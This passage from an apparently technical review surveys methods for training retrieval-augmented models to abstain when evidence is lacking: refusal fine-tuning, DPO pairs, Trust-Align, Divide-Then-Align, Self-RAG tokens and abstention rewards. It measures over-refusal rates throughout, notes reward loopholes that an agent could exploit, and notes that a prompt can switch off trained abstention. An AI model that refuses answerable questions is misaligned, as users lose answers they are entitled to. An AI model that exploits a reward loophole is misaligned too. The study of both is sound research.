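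Under the context-only standard, however, every refusal is correct when the model is given ten irrelevant documents. R-Tuning then has the highest correct abstention rate, at 71.7%, compared with 42.3% for in-context fine-tuning with irrelevant documents and 36.3% without training. A bank that wants answers only from its own documents would therefore rank R-Tuning above in-context fine-tuning, the reverse of Zhou and colleagues' ranking.

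Both refusal-trained models did badly under either standard when given a helpful document. The untrained model refused nothing and had the highest accuracy. The model trained with irrelevant documents refused 23.0% of questions even though one document contained the answer. Zhou and colleagues report a lower over-refusal rate of 17.1% for this model because they kept the original labels and counted only questions that the model knew without documents. They caution against relying on those labels here. They attribute the extra refusals to the trained models ignoring the helpful document and refusing questions they can't answer from internal knowledge. The training encourages this because it never included a helpful document.

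Adding training examples that contain both helpful and irrelevant documents stopped the model from refusing any question when a helpful document was present, but it also removed most of the useful refusals. The model refused only 6.0% of questions when all the documents were irrelevant.

Zhou and colleagues then added a decision step outside the model, as Joren's group had done. They measured uncertainty by how much a model's repeated answers disagree, both with and without documents. If uncertainty is low without documents, the system lets the model answer from memory, and it may refuse only if that uncertainty is high. With ten irrelevant documents, the decision step raised the accuracy of the model trained on irrelevant documents from 62.0% to 72.9% and lowered its over-refusal from 27.0% to 17.6%. A single threshold on uncertainty reached 67.3% accuracy, but over-refusal rose to 46.2%.

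### A banking model in production

Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) applied refusal training on a much larger scale in *FinRAG-12B*. They evaluate their own system, a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B that answers bank customers' questions from retrieved documents. Its training data include 17,795 refusal examples from real banking conversations. Each example pairs a customer's question with documents that are on the right topic but lack the answer, and the target response is "I don't know".

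They tried refusal ratios (refusals to other examples) from 10% to 30% and chose 22%, which made refusals 18% of all 98,648 examples. Above 26%, the model refused too many answerable questions. The first of two training stages taught the model to answer from documents and cite them, and included no refusals. In the second stage, refusals made up 46% of the examples.

The main test had 258 banking questions, some unanswerable. A judge model rated answer quality from 1 to 10. The F1 score covers only answerable questions and combines the share of answers that are correct with the share of questions answered.

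| Model | Refused | Answer quality | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 4.3% | 5.70 | 0.964 |
| FinRAG-12B | 12.0% | 6.21 | 0.936 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 5.72 | 0.900 |

Katerenchuk and colleagues describe FinRAG's 12.0% refusal rate as calibrated and GPT-4.1's 20.2% as over-refusal. Whether that is right depends on how many of the 258 test questions were unanswerable, and a separate experiment gives a minimum. A model trained on all the data at once refused 120 of the same questions (46.5%), and 39% of those refusals were correct, so at least about 47 questions, or 18% of the test, were unanswerable. A model that refused exactly the unanswerable questions would have refused more often than FinRAG, and perhaps about as often as GPT-4.1.

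In the same experiment, a model trained in two stages refused 34 questions, 19 of them correctly. Its correct abstention rate was at most about 40%, and it refused at least 7% of the answerable questions. The final FinRAG model differs slightly from this version, but it refused 31 questions, so its correct abstention rate cannot exceed about 66% even if every refusal was correct. Training made refusals more common than in the untrained model, which refused 11 questions, but the trained models still answered many unanswerable questions.

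Training in two stages produced much better answers than mixing all the data together, with quality scores of 5.91 and 3.28 respectively. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that order also matters when training models both to decline harmful requests and to admit ignorance. Models that learned to decline harmful requests before learning to admit ignorance lost general ability and gave fewer correct answers to factual questions. The reverse order preserved both abilities and still taught both kinds of response. A developer who adds abstention training to a model that has already had safety training may therefore need to check its ordinary answers as well.

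More than 40 financial institutions use FinRAG-12B. Katerenchuk and colleagues measured its effect using 3,297 customer queries from a large American credit union. FinRAG resolved 84.5% of its queries without passing them to a person, compared with 77.4% for the model it replaced. User satisfaction rose from 59.5% to 62.9%, but that increase is small enough to be chance. Both models used the same documents and search system, so the language model probably accounts for the higher resolution rate. But the older model, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, differed from FinRAG in size and in the rest of its training. The comparison also did not measure whether either model refused the right questions.

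## How do preference pairs teach when to answer and when to abstain?

Preference training pairs "I don't know" with a wrong answer that the model might otherwise give, and marks the wrong answer as the response to avoid. Supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" as the target leaves that wrong answer out of the data.

If the question is which laboratory contained Room 404 and the context includes the CERN passage, the preferred response is "CERN" and the rejected one is a refusal. If the context includes only the web-server passage, and the model can't answer correctly from memory, the refusal is preferred to an invented answer such as "MIT". Making refusals more likely everywhere would reduce the loss on the second pair but increase it on the first, so the model has to use the context to get both right. This works only if the pairs are reasonably balanced. If the refusal is preferred in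 most of them, the model can still reduce its overall loss by refusing more often regardless of the context.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual way of training on such pairs in *Direct Preference Optimization*, abbreviated DPO. For each pair, the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ),

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The symbols are:

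- x is the prompt, here the question with its documents.
- y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability from the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- β is a positive constant, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

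At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training on the web-server pair makes the refusal four times as likely as before and "MIT" half as likely, the bracket becomes log 4 − log ½ = log 8, and with β = 0.5 the loss falls to about 0.30. Each update also has a weight, which falls from 0.50 to 0.26 in this example, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

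The formula comes from reinforcement learning. There, the aim is to maximise a reward r(x,y) minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. The best possible model for that aim is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). A standard model of preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ at σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)). Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels out, which leaves the expression in the loss. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate new responses during training.

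The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If the refusal became half as likely and "MIT" became one-sixteenth as likely, the loss would also be 0.30. A model can therefore learn to avoid the wrong answer without becoming more likely to give the right response.

### How Trust-Align builds its pairs

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to retrieval in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. Their method, Trust-Align, trains models to the context-only standard, where every claim must come from the documents, although they acknowledge that many applications also need the model's own knowledge. A question counts as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in its known answer, which is a looser test than sufficient context.

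Trust-Align targets five errors: missing claims that the answer should contain, answering without support, refusing despite support, adding redundant citations, and citing documents that don't support the statement. Song and colleagues build the pairs as follows:

1. They select about 10,000 difficult questions from three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions whose answers are lists) and ELI5 (questions that need a long explanation).
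2. For each question they retrieve 100 passages and choose five that cover as much of the known answer as all 100.
3. They recombine passages into about 70,000 contexts. The insufficient ones contain passages similar to the supporting ones but without any of the known claims.
4. For sufficient contexts, GPT-4 joins the supported claims into the preferred response, and the researchers add citations. For the others, the preferred response is a fixed refusal.
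5. To obtain rejected responses, they fine-tune LLaMA-2-7B on the source datasets and run it on all the contexts. They rank its faulty responses by severity and keep the worst half, which leaves 19,000 pairs.

The rejected responses are mistakes that LLaMA-2-7B actually made. Of the 40,985 faulty responses, 13,067 answered without support, 8,786 refused despite support, and the rest had other errors. Before selection by severity, a refusal was therefore the preferred response in about a third of cases and the rejected one in about a fifth. Song and colleagues used the pairs to train nine different models, which may be prone to other errors than LLaMA-2-7B's.

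### Trust-Score

Song and colleagues measure the results with Trust-Score, the average of three F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

The refusal score is the average of two F1 scores, one for refusing and one for answering. In the invented set of 100 questions from earlier, 40 were unanswerable, and the model abstained on 37, 28 of them correctly. Its precision for refusing is 28/37 and its recall is 28/40, which gives an F1 of 72.7%. It attempted the other 63 questions, including 51 of the 60 answerable ones, which gives an F1 of 82.9% for answering and a refusal score of 77.8%. A wrong answer to an answerable question does not lower the score, which only measures whether the model attempted the answerable questions and abstained on the rest.

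The correctness score is based on the share of document-supported claims that each response contains. Its precision averages that share over all questions the model answered, and its recall averages it over all answerable questions. Correct claims from memory do not count if the documents do not support them.

The citation score combines the share of statements fully supported by the documents they cite with the share of citations that are not redundant. It covers only the questions the model answered, so a model that refuses almost everything can still score well. With an instruction to refuse and two worked examples, the untrained LLaMA-3-8B answered 14 of 948 ASQA questions, yet had a citation score of 86.5%. Its Trust-Score was only 39.4% because the other two parts of the Trust-Score were very low.

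### What Trust-Align achieved

The nine models came from the LLaMA, Qwen-2.5 and Phi-3.5 families and had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Testing each on three datasets gave 27 comparisons. Trust-Align had a higher Trust-Score than the competing methods in 26 of them and a higher refusal score in all 27. Citations improved in 24. Correctness improved for all nine models on QAMPARI, but for only five on ELI5 and two on ASQA.

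The headline gains compare Trust-Align with FRONT, a method that trains models to find supporting quotes before writing a cited answer. These are the scores for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Test set | Answerable questions | Trust-Score, FRONT | Trust-Score, Trust-Align | Refusal score, FRONT | Refusal score, Trust-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64% | 56.7% | 69.2% | 41.6% | 65.5% |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 18.9% | 55.0% | 22.8% | 70.7% |
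| ELI5 | 21% | 27.2% | 44.9% | 17.9% | 63.6% |

FRONT answered at least 99% of the questions in each set, so it did worst where most questions were unanswerable. These gains show that training a model to abstain helps, but they don't show whether the training has to use preference pairs.

The better comparison for that is with SFT on Trust-Align's preferred responses alone. DPO had the higher Trust-Score in 26 of 27 comparisons, but its effect on refusals was mixed. The over-refusal rates below are calculated from the published share of answerable ASQA questions that each model attempted.

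| Model | Correct abstention, SFT | Correct abstention, DPO | Over-refusal, SFT | Over-refusal, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 36.7% | 55.3% | 10.5% | 23.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 51.2% | 64.8% | 19.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 38.2% | 71.0% | 17.4% | 39.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 51.8% | 51.5% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 51.5% | 42.3% | 21.2% | 11.0% |

DPO raised both rates for seven of the nine models, including the first three in the table. It mostly made models refuse more often, and only some became clearly better at choosing which questions to refuse. LLaMA-3-8B's refusal score fell slightly, from 66.1% to 65.5%, and almost all of its gain in Trust-Score over SFT came from better citations.

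Models with similar Trust-Scores can also behave very differently. GPT-4, when instructed to refuse, scored 69.7% on ASQA, almost the same as the trained LLaMA-3-8B. But GPT-4 abstained on only 29% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 65% for the LLaMA model, and refused 4% of the answerable ones, compared with 32%. A developer would prefer the LLaMA model if the main concern were invented answers, and GPT-4 if it were useful answers. These figures come from Trust-Align's developers, so independent tests are important for judging how much its models over-refuse.

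### Divide-Then-Align

Sun and colleagues designed Divide-Then-Align for the combined standard. They object that earlier robustness training mixes useful and useless passages into the context but always keeps the correct answer as the target. This teaches the model to ignore useless passages when it knows the answer, and to find the answer when the documents contain it. But when neither the model nor the documents have the answer, the model is still trained to produce one.

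Two of the robustness-trained models that Sun and colleagues tested, RAAT and Ret-Robust, never abstained, even when the prompt included a worked example of a refusal. The original LLaMA models didn't either, so the test doesn't show that robustness training caused this. A third robustness-trained model, ChatQA, abstained on 10.2% of unanswerable questions, while the LLaMA-3-8B model it was based on abstained on none.

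Divide-Then-Align builds different pairs for each of the four combinations of what the model knows and what the documents contain:

| Model knows it | Documents contain it | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with the useless documents |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with or without the documents |
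| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with or without the documents; the correct answer |

In the last row, Sun and colleagues reject even the correct answer, because a model with no basis for it could only have guessed.

Their training objective adds three losses:

L = L(DPO) + 1.0 × L(SFT) + 0.5 × L(class).

The paper describes the first term as the standard DPO loss, although the printed formula leaves out the reference model. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response. The researchers added it after finding that DPO mostly made rejected responses less likely instead of improving the preferred ones, which the loss permits. The third term uses an extra output layer that predicts which of the four rows the question belongs to.

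Sun and colleagues applied this training to the three robustness-trained models, using 10,000 preference examples. They tested on 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, each with three retrieved passages, and published pooled results from a single run. The over-refusal rates below are calculated from their other figures. The last column covers questions whose answers the model knew but the documents didn't contain.

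| Model | Accuracy | Correct abstention | Over-refusal | Known but not in documents, answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, RAAT | 46.2% | 0% | 0% | 76.3% |
| with Divide-Then-Align | 64.1% | 65.0% | 21% | 68.9% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, Ret-Robust | 51.6% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| with Divide-Then-Align | 64.8% | 56.7% | 12% | 76.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, ChatQA | 46.1% | 10.2% | 2% | 54.5% |
| with Divide-Then-Align | 65.5% | 67.9% | 17% | 62.8% |

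Training with preference pairs raised accuracy by 13 to 19 points. The simplest strong baseline was SFT on the same data with worked examples in the prompt. On LLaMA-2-7B, where preference pairs raised accuracy by almost 18 points, this baseline reached 59.7%, about three-quarters of the same gain.

Showing the model its errors appears to help it abstain correctly. In the most direct test, removing the wrong answers from the rejected responses lowered LLaMA-2-7B's correct abstention from 65.0% to 38.5%. Removing parts of the training objective had larger effects. Without the SFT term, the model abstained on only 3.5% of unanswerable questions. Without the DPO term, it abstained on 78.6% of them but also refused about 54% of the answerable ones, compared with 21% under the full method.

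DPO thus reduced over-refusal in Divide-Then-Align, whereas it usually increased it in Trust-Align. This may be because Divide-Then-Align uses "I don't know" as a rejected response for every type of answerable question, while Trust-Align does so only where LLaMA-2-7B had wrongly refused. Both groups found it essential to include pairs in which a refusal is the preferred response, since models trained without them answered every question.

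### One question, two opposite pairs

Suppose a model can answer from its parameters that the room was at CERN, but it receives only the web-server passage. Trust-Align uses the refusal as the preferred response, and if "CERN" was the response collected from LLaMA-2-7B, it uses that correct answer as the rejected one. Divide-Then-Align uses "CERN" as the preferred response and "I don't know" as the rejected one. Swapping y⁺ and y⁻ in the loss pushes the model in the opposite direction, so a developer who merged the two datasets without choosing a standard would train the model both to answer and to refuse in such cases.

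Sun and colleagues tested a version of their method that used only the documents to decide when the model should abstain, as Trust-Align does. With this version, LLaMA-2-7B correctly answered 43.4% of the questions that it knew but the documents didn't cover, compared with 68.9% for the version that used the combined standard. Overall accuracy was 58.9% instead of 64.1%. But they graded both versions by the combined standard. Under the context-only standard, the model should have refused all of the questions that the documents didn't cover, so the 43.4% would count as failures.

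The choice also affects what a user can check. Trust-Align's answers come with citations, but no document could support "CERN" here. Divide-Then-Align doesn't train the model to cite, so the user can't tell whether an answer came from a passage or from memory.

### When the probe of the model's knowledge is wrong

Divide-Then-Align depends on correctly identifying what the model can answer without the documents. A mistake matters most when the documents don't contain the answer, because it swaps the preferred and rejected responses. It matters little when they do, since the correct answer is preferred either way.

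Sun and colleagues ask the model each question ten times without documents and set the threshold at 1.0, which presumably means that all ten answers must be correct. A model that recalls "CERN" in 90% of attempts would pass this test only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. The other 65% of the time, "I don't know" becomes the preferred response and "CERN" a rejected one. SFT with the same wrong label would only make the refusal more likely, but DPO also directly penalizes the correct answer, which the model usually gives.

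The opposite mistake is rarer, since a model that is right half the time would pass about once in a thousand tries. But faulty automatic grading can still cause it. The grader checks for the wording of the known answer, so it would accept a response that lists several laboratories including CERN. Training then teaches the model to answer without reliable knowledge, which is the behavior the method is meant to remove.

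The published accuracy may not reveal these errors, because the test labels also depend on the original model's answers. If the probe wrongly labels a test question as unknown, an abstention counts as correct. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model's performance varies with the prompt, so their probe may miss some of its knowledge. They varied the number of pairs, the share of refusals and the loss weights, but not the probe's threshold.

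Trust-Align avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing what the model remembers. Both methods can still be wrong about whether the documents contain the answer. Sun and colleagues use GPT-4o to check this, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 examples. If GPT-4o misses an answer in the documents that the model doesn't already know, the resulting pair marks a correct, supported answer as the rejected response.

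## Can a model be trained to judge its own evidence with special tokens?

Developers can train a model to write its judgement of the retrieved documents into its output as a special token, which software can read and act on. A model trained on preference pairs, by contrast, answers or refuses without showing the user how it judged the documents. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of these special tokens, called reflection tokens.

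### Four tokens and how the model learns them

| Token | What it judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether the next sentence needs a search | Yes, no, or continue with the passage already found |
| Relevance | Whether a passage has useful information for the question | Relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | How far a passage backs the sentence just written | Fully, partially, not at all |
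| Usefulness | How helpful the response is, whether or not it is true | 1 to 5 |

None of these tokens indicates whether the documents together are sufficient. The support token shows only how well a single passage supports a single sentence. For the question about Upper Denton, "the Tyne and the Irthing" should therefore get at most partial support from either supporting passage, even though the two together contain the full answer.

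Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label between 3,831 and 19,317 examples for each token type. They checked 20 labels of each type themselves and agreed with 95% of those for relevance and retrieval, 90% for support and 80% for usefulness. They then trained LLaMA-2-7B as a critic to reproduce GPT-4's labels. The critic matched GPT-4 on about 94% of the retrieval and support labels, 80% of the relevance labels and 74% of the usefulness labels.

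The critic then annotated about 146,000 existing pairs of instructions and responses. Where it marked a sentence as needing a search, a retriever fetched passages and the critic labelled them. The researchers inserted one passage and its labels into the response, choosing a supporting passage if there was one. A second model, the generator, learned to predict the words and reflection tokens in these annotated responses, with the text of the inserted passages excluded from the training loss. The trained generator writes the reflection tokens itself, without the critic.

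If no passage supported the sentence, the procedure picked one of the unhelpful passages at random and left the sentence unchanged. One training example, about delegating the work for an event, includes a passage on software design workshops. The critic labelled the passage irrelevant, and the response continues by describing a graphic designer who makes the invitations. The generator therefore learns to flag bad evidence and then continue with the answer. The procedure never replaces an unsupported answer with an abstention.

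### How Self-RAG scores a sentence

When the trained model answers a question, it works one sentence at a time:

1. The model predicts the retrieval token. The system searches if the probability of "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" combined, exceeds a threshold, which was 0.2 in most of the tests.
2. The retriever returns several passages, five by default.
3. The model processes each passage separately and in parallel. For each one it writes a relevance token, a candidate sentence, a support token and a usefulness token.
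4. The system scores the candidates, keeps the best two and continues from each. At the end it returns the sequence with the highest score.

The score of a candidate sentence yₜ written from passage d is

f(yₜ, d) = p(yₜ | x, d, earlier sentences) + w₁s(relevance) + w₂s(support) + w₃s(usefulness).

Here x is the question and p is the probability that the model gives the sentence. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are 1, 1 and 0.5 by default, and a developer can change them without retraining. The system calculates each s from the probabilities of a token's possible values, so it uses more information than the single value the model would write:

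- s(relevance) is the probability of "relevant" as a share of "relevant" and "irrelevant" combined.
- s(support) is the probability of "fully" plus half the probability of "partially", after the three probabilities have been scaled to add up to 1.
- s(usefulness) is an average in which the ratings from 1 to 5 count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Suppose the user asks which laboratory contained Room 404, and the search finds only the web-server passage and a passage about early computer networks at MIT. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

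| | Web-server passage | MIT passage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate sentence | "The room was at Bell Labs." | "The room was at MIT." |
| Probability of the sentence | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Relevance score | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Support: fully, partially, not at all | 0.05, 0.20, 0.75 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Support score | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Usefulness score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.40 | 1.50 |

The system returns "The room was at MIT", even though the model assigns a 60% probability that the passage gives this sentence no support.

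### Ranking and abstaining

The system followed its scoring rule correctly, because 1.50 is more than 1.40. Subtracting 1 from both totals would not change the choice, since a ranking depends only on the differences between scores. A candidate written from the CERN passage might have scored 3, but without that passage the system picks the better of two bad candidates.

To abstain, the system needs an absolute standard, such as refusing when no candidate has a support score above 0.5. The total score would be a poor basis for this rule, because a fluent sentence with almost no support could score 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 2.45, while an awkward sentence with strong support could score 0.15 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.15 = 2.00. Any threshold between the two would accept the poorly supported sentence and reject the well-supported one. The alternative is to train the model to refuse when the evidence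 is missing, as the fine-tuning and preference methods do.

Asai and colleagues mention an optional filter that discards any sentence whose support token is "no support". In the example, it would probably remove both candidates, and a developer would have to decide what the system returns instead. One of their ablations (tests that remove or change part of a system) is called "hard constraints", but it changes the rule for when to search and doesn't test the filter.

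The paper's ablations show that the support token helps the system choose between candidates. Removing the support score from the ranking worsened results on ASQA, although that test used only 150 questions. Giving the score more weight made citations more accurate but the text less fluent. In the main ASQA results, 66.9% of the 7B model's citations were accurate, compared with 5.0% for a LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on the same responses without passages or tokens. The two models scored about the same on answer correctness, at 30.0% and 31.0% respectively. These tests all measure answer quality, so they don't show whether a system could also use the token to decide when to refuse.

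A threshold on support would also fail whenever the token is wrong. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, Self-RAG retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris, and named Harris as the author. It labelled the passage relevant and the answer fully supported, but human annotators judged both labels incorrect. Asai and colleagues report that the tokens mostly agreed with the annotators in a sample of 50 outputs, but a book with a similar title is the kind of distractor that a retrieval system needs to judge reliably.

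In another published output, the model wrote that the banker Rory Tapner had been chief executive of Coutts since 2010. According to its source, he stepped down in 2015. The model's token correctly labelled the sentence as contradicting the source, but the sentence stayed in the response.

### Self-RAG's refusals in an independent test

Song and colleagues used the released Self-RAG models as baselines for Trust-Align. They published each model's refusal score and the number of questions it answered, which together determine the two rates below. Each cell gives the correct abstention rate first and the over-refusal rate second.

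| Test set | Self-RAG 7B | Self-RAG 13B | Trust-Align, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 55% / 23% |
| QAMPARI | 5% / 1% | 33% / 14% | 81% / 36% |
| ELI5 | 29% / 16% | 82% / 64% | 84% / 57% |

On ASQA, both Self-RAG models answered all 948 questions, including the 338 whose documents supported no part of the known answer. The 7B model's citation score was 63.5%, so it could often cite passages properly even though it did not decline when no passage supported an answer. Song and colleagues count a response as a refusal only if it makes no claims, so an answer followed by a "no support" token still counts as an answer.

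The 13B model did refuse often on ELI5, but it also declined almost two-thirds of the answerable questions. Its refusals seem to depend more on the type of question than on the evidence. The procedure that inserted the reflection tokens never creates a refusal, so the refusals must have another source, possibly chatbot conversations in the training data. The comparison also favours Trust-Align, whose training questions came from all three datasets. Self-RAG's training data included only one of the three, ASQA, where it never refused.

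### Training a verdict on the whole search

Later work still has the model write a judgement but changes what it judges. *Learning to Retrieve and Reason on Knowledge Graph through Active Self-Reflection* (2025) stays close to Self-RAG. It uses four token types for steps through a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and like Self-RAG, it scores the possible paths against each other. Other researchers work with search agents, which write their own queries over many turns and must decide when to stop.

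In *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) train an agent to judge whether its whole search is complete, using a method they call SARL. In training, the agent searches and answers. The same model then reviews the search record in a fresh context, lists what the question requires, checks which requirements the evidence meets, and ends with "complete" or "incomplete". If the verdict is "incomplete", the agent receives the review as a message and continues searching before it answers again. This repeats until the verdict is "complete" or the agent reaches the 32-turn limit.

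The reward for a search with n reviews is

R = r(final) × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.5 × r(review).

The first term rewards a correct final answer and shrinks by a fifth with each extra review, which encourages the agent to search thoroughly the first time. The second depends on how the answer changed after a review:

| Before the review | After it | r(review) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 1.0 |
| Correct | Correct | 1.0 |
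| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −2.0 |

Correcting a wrong answer earns no more than keeping a correct one, because otherwise the agent could profit from giving a wrong answer first.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 45,000 questions and tested it on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 to judge whether the answers were correct. SARL averaged 42.9%, compared with 34.5% for the best competing search agent. SARL did much better on multi-step questions (27.2% against 17.2% on MuSiQue) but not on Natural Questions, where it scored 50.8% and a competing system scored 51.5%.

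Two competing methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek, write their reflections into the search record at every turn, much as Self-RAG does. They averaged 26.0% and 30.8%, and both became unstable in training. AutoRefine ended up making fewer than one search per question on average. Lee and colleagues blame the growing length of the record, a problem their separate review avoids. They ran both competing methods themselves, with a higher turn limit than earlier work had used, so the result may reflect long searches more than written reflections in general.

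SARL is good evidence that training on sufficiency verdicts improves search, but it is not a method for abstaining. A verdict of "incomplete" leads to another search, and at the turn limit the agent's last answer stands. The first term of the reward is no higher for an abstention than for a wrong guess. The finished agent also runs without the review that produces the verdict.

Rewarding correct answers can make a model abstain less often than it did before training. *EchoSpec* (2026) describes an experiment with Search-R1, a training method that rewards agents when their final answer matches the known one. Qwen2.5-7B initially abstained on 47% of questions whose key evidence had been deleted. Within 100 training steps, that rate fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run. SARL may have a similar effect because it combines its review reward with the same kind of outcome reward.

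Some methods train a model to decide when to stop searching without checking whether the documents are sufficient. *AutoSearch* (2026) has the agent attempt an answer after every search and rewards it for stopping at the first point where it can answer correctly. *SAAS* (2026) compares attempts with and without search to identify questions that don't need it. Both methods treat facts from memory the same as facts from passages, which fits the combined standard but not the context-only standard.

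Other designs connect the verdict more directly to abstention. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lets a search agent choose abstention as its final action. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) trains an estimator to predict, before the model answers, how likely it is to be right with the evidence at hand. The researchers get the training targets by having the model answer repeatedly with different parts of the evidence. If the model is right in 3 of 10 attempts with one of two supporting passages and in 9 of 10 with both, the targets are 0.3 and 0.9. Unlike Self-RAG's total score, these numbers have a fixed meaning, so a developer can set a threshold on them.

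### Does the verdict control the answer?

When a model writes "insufficient" and then abstains, the verdict may not have caused the abstention. The same reading of the documents could have produced both separately, in which case correcting the verdict would not correct the answer. Agreement between verdicts and answers can't rule this out.

A better test keeps the question and documents fixed and changes only the verdict. Suppose a model writes "insufficient" for 100 questions and abstains on 80 of them. The researchers then force it to write "sufficient" for the same questions and let it continue. If it now abstains on only 10, the verdict largely controls whether the model answers. If it still abstains on 75, the verdict has little effect. The test also needs a control in which neutral text replaces the verdict, since any unexpected text might change the model's behavior.

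In Self-RAG, the support token comes after the sentence it judges, so it can affect whether the system selects that sentence but not how the model writes it. The ASQA ablation, which removes the support score from the ranking, confirms that the token affects selection. The relevance token comes before the sentence and could influence its wording, but this ablation doesn't test that.

Outside retrieval, *Why2Speak* (2026) tests how much a model's written reasoning affects its decision to intervene or hold back. It compares the model's decisions after the full reasoning, after half of it, and after half of it plus neutral filler as long as the missing part. The content of the reasoning had a "measurable but modest" effect. A written verdict in a retrieval system may have more influence because it is short and states the decision outright, but developers would need to test this.

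Finding a verdict in a model's internal activity wouldn't show that the verdict determines the model's final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped a model's internal state just before the model mentioned a possible answer in its reasoning. This strongly changed which answer it mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The paper calls this result exploratory and warns against concluding that the swapped state has no effect on the final answer.

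An instruction can also override what the model learned about abstaining. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* trained a model with the option to abstain and then told it at test time to always answer, which it readily did. That was useful in the study, but a careless prompt could switch off the trained behaviour in the same way.

Developers can avoid this uncertainty by having a program enforce the verdict. Weiwei Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, breaks a question into requirements and uses a fixed logical rule to check whether the retrieved pages meet all of them. For Upper Denton, the requirements would be the road the village lies on and the two valleys that contained it. If one is missing, the system withholds the answer and searches for that fact. Given the same evidence, the rule matched a fast commercial model's sufficiency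 labels without another model call.

Because such a gate makes the verdict control the answer, the verdict has to be right. A model gated by Self-RAG's tokens would still have named Sam Harris as the author of *The Lie*. A gate can also make a model look more cautious than it is, because the user sees the same verdict whether the model found the evidence insufficient or a validation rule overrode its judgement. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) therefore separates the two cases.

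## How much reward should an honest non-answer earn?

Right-or-wrong scoring gives a model no incentive to abstain. In reinforcement learning, developers can change this by scoring abstentions separately. That score determines how likely the model must be to answer correctly for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

### The break-even point

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −c and an abstention earns r. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

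p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c.

This is more than r only if

p > (r + c)/(1 + c).

If wrong answers cost nothing (c = 0), the break-even point is simply r. A model with a 20% chance of being right should therefore guess if r is 0.1 and abstain if r is 0.3. If wrong answers cost a full point, the same calculation gives higher thresholds:

| Wrong answer | Abstention | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|
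| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| −1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| −1 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 75% |

The second and fourth rows have the same threshold because they are the same reward on different scales. Doubling the scores 1, 0.5 and 0 and subtracting 1 gives 1, 0 and −1.

The probability p counts every correct answer, whether it comes from a passage in the context, a memorised fact or a lucky guess, so this kind of reward is close to the combined standard. A reward for the context-only standard would also need labels for the evidence.

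### Why a small reward can have a large effect

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, scores them, and converts each reward R into an advantage:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that group.

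Consider a group of eight with seven wrong answers worth 0 and one abstention worth r. The mean is r/8, so the abstention lies 7r/8 above it. The standard deviation is r√7/8. Dividing one by the other gives the abstention an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and r cancels out. An abstention reward of 0.01 therefore has the same effect in this group as a reward of 0.9. (Many programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which matters only if r is tiny too.)

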